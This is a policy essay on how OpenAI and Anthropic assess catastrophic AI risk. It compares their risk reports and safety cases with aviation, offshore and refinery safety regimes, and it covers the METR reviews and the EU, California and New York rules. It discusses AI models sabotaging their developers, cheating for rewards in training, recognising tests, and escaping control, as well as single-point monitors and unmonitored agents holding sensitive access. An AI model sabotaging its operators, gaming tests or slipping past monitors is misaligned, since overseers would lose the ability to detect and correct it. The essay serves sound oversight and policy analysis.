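OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons the company had in August 2026 to worry about its unreleased models: an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level for hacking. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, requires strong safeguards before release for "High" models, and during development as well for "Critical" ones.

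The next month OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and gets rewards for success. According to The Indian Express, the company called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said that new abilities at each level made it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. Aviation is an odd comparison because airliners generally fly without a safety case. In November OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases.

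The guidelines partly address the complaint from York, since they apply while a model is in training. Under them, developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating, attack their own test environments to find gaps, and keep uneditable records of what agents do. But the guidelines cover only training, not what happens when staff or customers use the model.

They are also a list of safeguards, and a safety case would need an argument that the safeguards are enough. One recommendation is a live monitor that alerts a member of staff and automatically pauses the training run. This closely resembles the petrol tank's alarm and trip. If the person and the automatic pause both depend on the same monitor detecting the problem, they are one layer of protection, however quickly the person responds. A safety case would need to specify how often the monitor misses a dangerous action and what would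 catch the ones it misses.

### What is in Anthropic's risk reports

In October 2025, Anthropic published a trial risk report, along with an internal review of it and one by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of Anthropic's models contributing to a later catastrophe through their own actions was very low but not fully negligible. Version 3 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary safety policy, then required such reports every three to six months.

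The first under the new policy, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February, assesses the company as a whole, including models that only its staff use. It gives a verdict on four kinds of catastrophic risk:

| Risk | Anthropic's verdict in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| An AI model sabotages the organisation using it | Very low but not negligible |
| AI speeds up research so much that it upsets the balance of power or escapes control | Very low |
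| People with few resources make known chemical or biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
| Better-resourced groups make new ones | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

Words such as "low" are hard to compare with any limit. If "low" included a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a catastrophe that killed everyone, the risk to each member of the public would be ten times HSE's limit. Where Anthropic does use a number, the number describes the size of the harm. The company gives priority to kinds of sabotage that could raise the chance of a global catastrophe by half or more. An increase of half would add one percentage point to a starting chance of 2%, but only a hundredth of a point to a starting chance of 0.02%.

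Anthropic also distinguishes between the risk it adds to what other developers already impose and the risk there would be if every developer behaved as it does. The distinction is informative, but a developer could use it to excuse a risk that others also impose, and a fuel depot's leaking tank is not excused because the depot next door leaks too.

Anthropic's test for accepting risk differs from anything in HSE's framework. The company concludes that its work passes a "societal cost-benefit test" because staying in business lets it do other useful things, such as informing the public about AI. Under ALARP, a company must defend its decision to reject a particular safety measure. Anthropic's test instead weighs the risks against the good the company might do, which gives a reader little help in judging whether the company should have done more to reduce those risks.

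Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August is much closer to a safety case, at least on misalignment, meaning models with goals their developers did not intend. Anthropic builds this part from eight numbered claims:

| Claim | What Anthropic argues |
|---|---|
| 1 | The models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they can use covertly |
| 2 | Known misalignment should do little harm |
| 3 | Severe misalignment that affects a model everywhere, and that nobody has noticed, is very unlikely |
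| 4 | Unnoticed misalignment that appears only in some situations should do little harm |
| 5 | Safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe from the misalignment in claims 2 and 4 |
| 6 | Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent one from the misalignment in claim 3 |
| 7 | Anthropic has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong |
| 8 | The risk that somebody has deliberately built in misalignment is low |

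People who write safety cases tend to assume Claim 7, but Anthropic defends it, as Bloomfield and Rushby would want. Anthropic also lists reasons the assessment might be wrong, which a safety engineer would call residual doubts. For example, models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and their abilities might change suddenly with scale.

The report includes a review of the assessment, written by Claude, Anthropic's own AI model. Claude may well spot errors that people missed, but its approval should count for very little, because the question is whether models like Claude are trustworthy.

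The two companies' approaches compare as follows:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards | Dangerous capabilities, such as hacking; misaligned actions during training | Four kinds of catastrophe in February and three in August, with specific routes to sabotage |
| Likelihoods | Capability levels, such as "High" and "Critical" | Verbal ratings, such as "very low" |
| Argument | Reports on how its safeguards work, with safety cases as the goal | Numbered claims about misalignment; looser reasoning about the other risks |
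| Acceptance | Each capability level calls for stronger safeguards | A general weighing of risks and benefits |
| Review | An internal safety group advises the company's leaders | METR has reviewed several reports |

Anthropic's commitment to outside review is weaker than its practice. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company promised only to "work towards" comprehensive public review and can change the policy at any time. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he writes that the trust that helps govern Anthropic could have asked for an outside review of the August report but had not.

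### What METR agreed with

METR reviewed the misalignment section anyway (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had said, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and much less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

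Only the first of Anthropic's eight claims is mainly about what the models can do. Claim 3 depends on how Anthropic trained and tested the models, and claims 5 and 6 depend on its safeguards. METR therefore accepted the conclusion but doubted much of the argument for it.

The same thing could happen at the petrol depot. An inspector might think poorly of the alarm and the trip but still agree that the tank is unlikely to overflow, because the depot never fills it more than halfway. The depot's manager could truthfully report that the inspector had called the tank safe. But if the depot started filling the tank to the top, the inspector would no longer agree.

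Invented figures show how much this can matter. Suppose a company and its reviewer both put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.05%, but for different reasons:

| | Company | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| The model has dangerous goals | 1% | 10% |
| If so, it is capable enough to cause a catastrophe | 50% | 1% |
| If so, the safeguards fail to stop it | 10% | 50% |
| Chance of a catastrophe | 0.05% | 0.05% |
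| The same, for a later model that is certainly capable enough | 0.1% | 5% |

The company and the reviewer agree completely about today's model, but the reviewer's estimate for the later model is 50 times the company's. A regulator who recorded only that both called the risk low would miss this disagreement.

Anthropic's reasoning in February supports the reviewer's concern. The company said that sabotage would be very unlikely if models could not reliably do complex technical work and people closely checked what they did. If models did such work with very little oversight, as a senior engineer does, it thought serious sabotage would be "highly plausible", depending on the models' goals and on monitoring. These are the parts of the argument METR trusted least, and they will matter most as models improve.

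This one review is limited evidence. It was relatively lightweight, and Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages. It did neither, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions, though that power may still make reviewers more careful about what they write. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared in that version.

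In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR wrote that Anthropic had not adequately supported its February conclusion that the risk from automated R&D was very low. METR had more access when it reviewed the August version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, it agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, but based this on what it expected from future models.

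### Why a company might report risk instead of arguing for safety

Joshua Clymer, who led one of the 2024 proposals, now considers risk reports the better framing for the near term. The August report shows one reason to agree with him, which is that a risk report can contain bad news and still count as a risk report.

Anthropic's report contained a good deal of bad news. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company left these filters off for contractors' conversations for eleven months. Anthropic also revised its February verdict, raising its estimate of the risk of a catastrophe, and described a case in which unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources.

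The filters were probably already off in February, when Anthropic listed them among its safeguards. The equivalent at the depot would be a safety case that cited the trip after a technician had switched it off. Tests of the model would not have revealed the problem, which supports the York researchers' view that an argument about AI safety has to cover how the company operates as well as what the model can do.

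A company that had to show its models were safe before using them would have had a strong reason to describe the same facts more gently, or to leave them out. The AI safety researcher who expected companies to carry on even without an adequate safety case has the same worry. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case should collect evidence about risk throughout development. They are right about good safety cases, but companies also write bad ones, such as the Nimrod's.

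Companies are free to report bad news in a risk report, but nothing in particular has to happen next. Anthropic raised its estimate and kept operating. Risk reports don't need a regulator's acceptance, unlike offshore safety cases, which HSE must accept. In a dispute recounted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin, an AI safety campaigner, complained that version 3 of the policy had abandoned Anthropic's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about the risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

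Clymer's view therefore seems right for a company that will probably go ahead with a release whatever the document concludes. But it would be a poor reason for a regulator that can stop a release to accept a risk report instead of a safety case.

### What the law requires

European rules come closest to requiring a safety case. The EU's AI Act makes developers of the most capable general-purpose models assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and they can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Developers who follow the code's safety chapter have to consider four risks in particular: loss of human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. They estimate how likely and severe the harm could be and compare the result with criteria they set in advance, leaving a margin for error.

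They must then give the EU's AI Office a report that justifies in detail why the model's risks are acceptable. They must also state the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. For an argument based on limited capabilities, an obvious condition would be an improvement in the model or the tools around it. The code also calls for independent outside evaluation, with some exceptions.

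A report that did all this well would amount to a safety case. But the developer chooses its own criteria and can release the model without the AI Office's approval. The office can demand changes only after release, so the arrangement is weaker than Britain's offshore regime.

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 and requires less. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and then follow it. They must publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and send the state government summaries of the risks from models they use internally. They also have to report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. Developers don't have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, and the law doesn't define what level would be too high.

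New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. As in California, companies will have to disclose their approach to safety but not show that it is good enough.

The companies have responded with separate documents. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit the Californian and European rules. It covers the models OpenAI has released and, in some cases, the danger that a model used inside the company could get around human oversight. Anthropic also deals with SB 53 outside its risk reports, so those reports are mostly voluntary. Calvin complained that Anthropic's compliance framework had no binding provisions on the models the company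 uses internally, which are the main subject of its misalignment argument.

The American laws resemble the rules that applied to Chevron's refinery before the 2012 fire. A regulator can find out whether a company has a procedure and may punish it for breaking that procedure, but no one has to accept the company's safety argument before it releases a model, even if the reasoning is poor.
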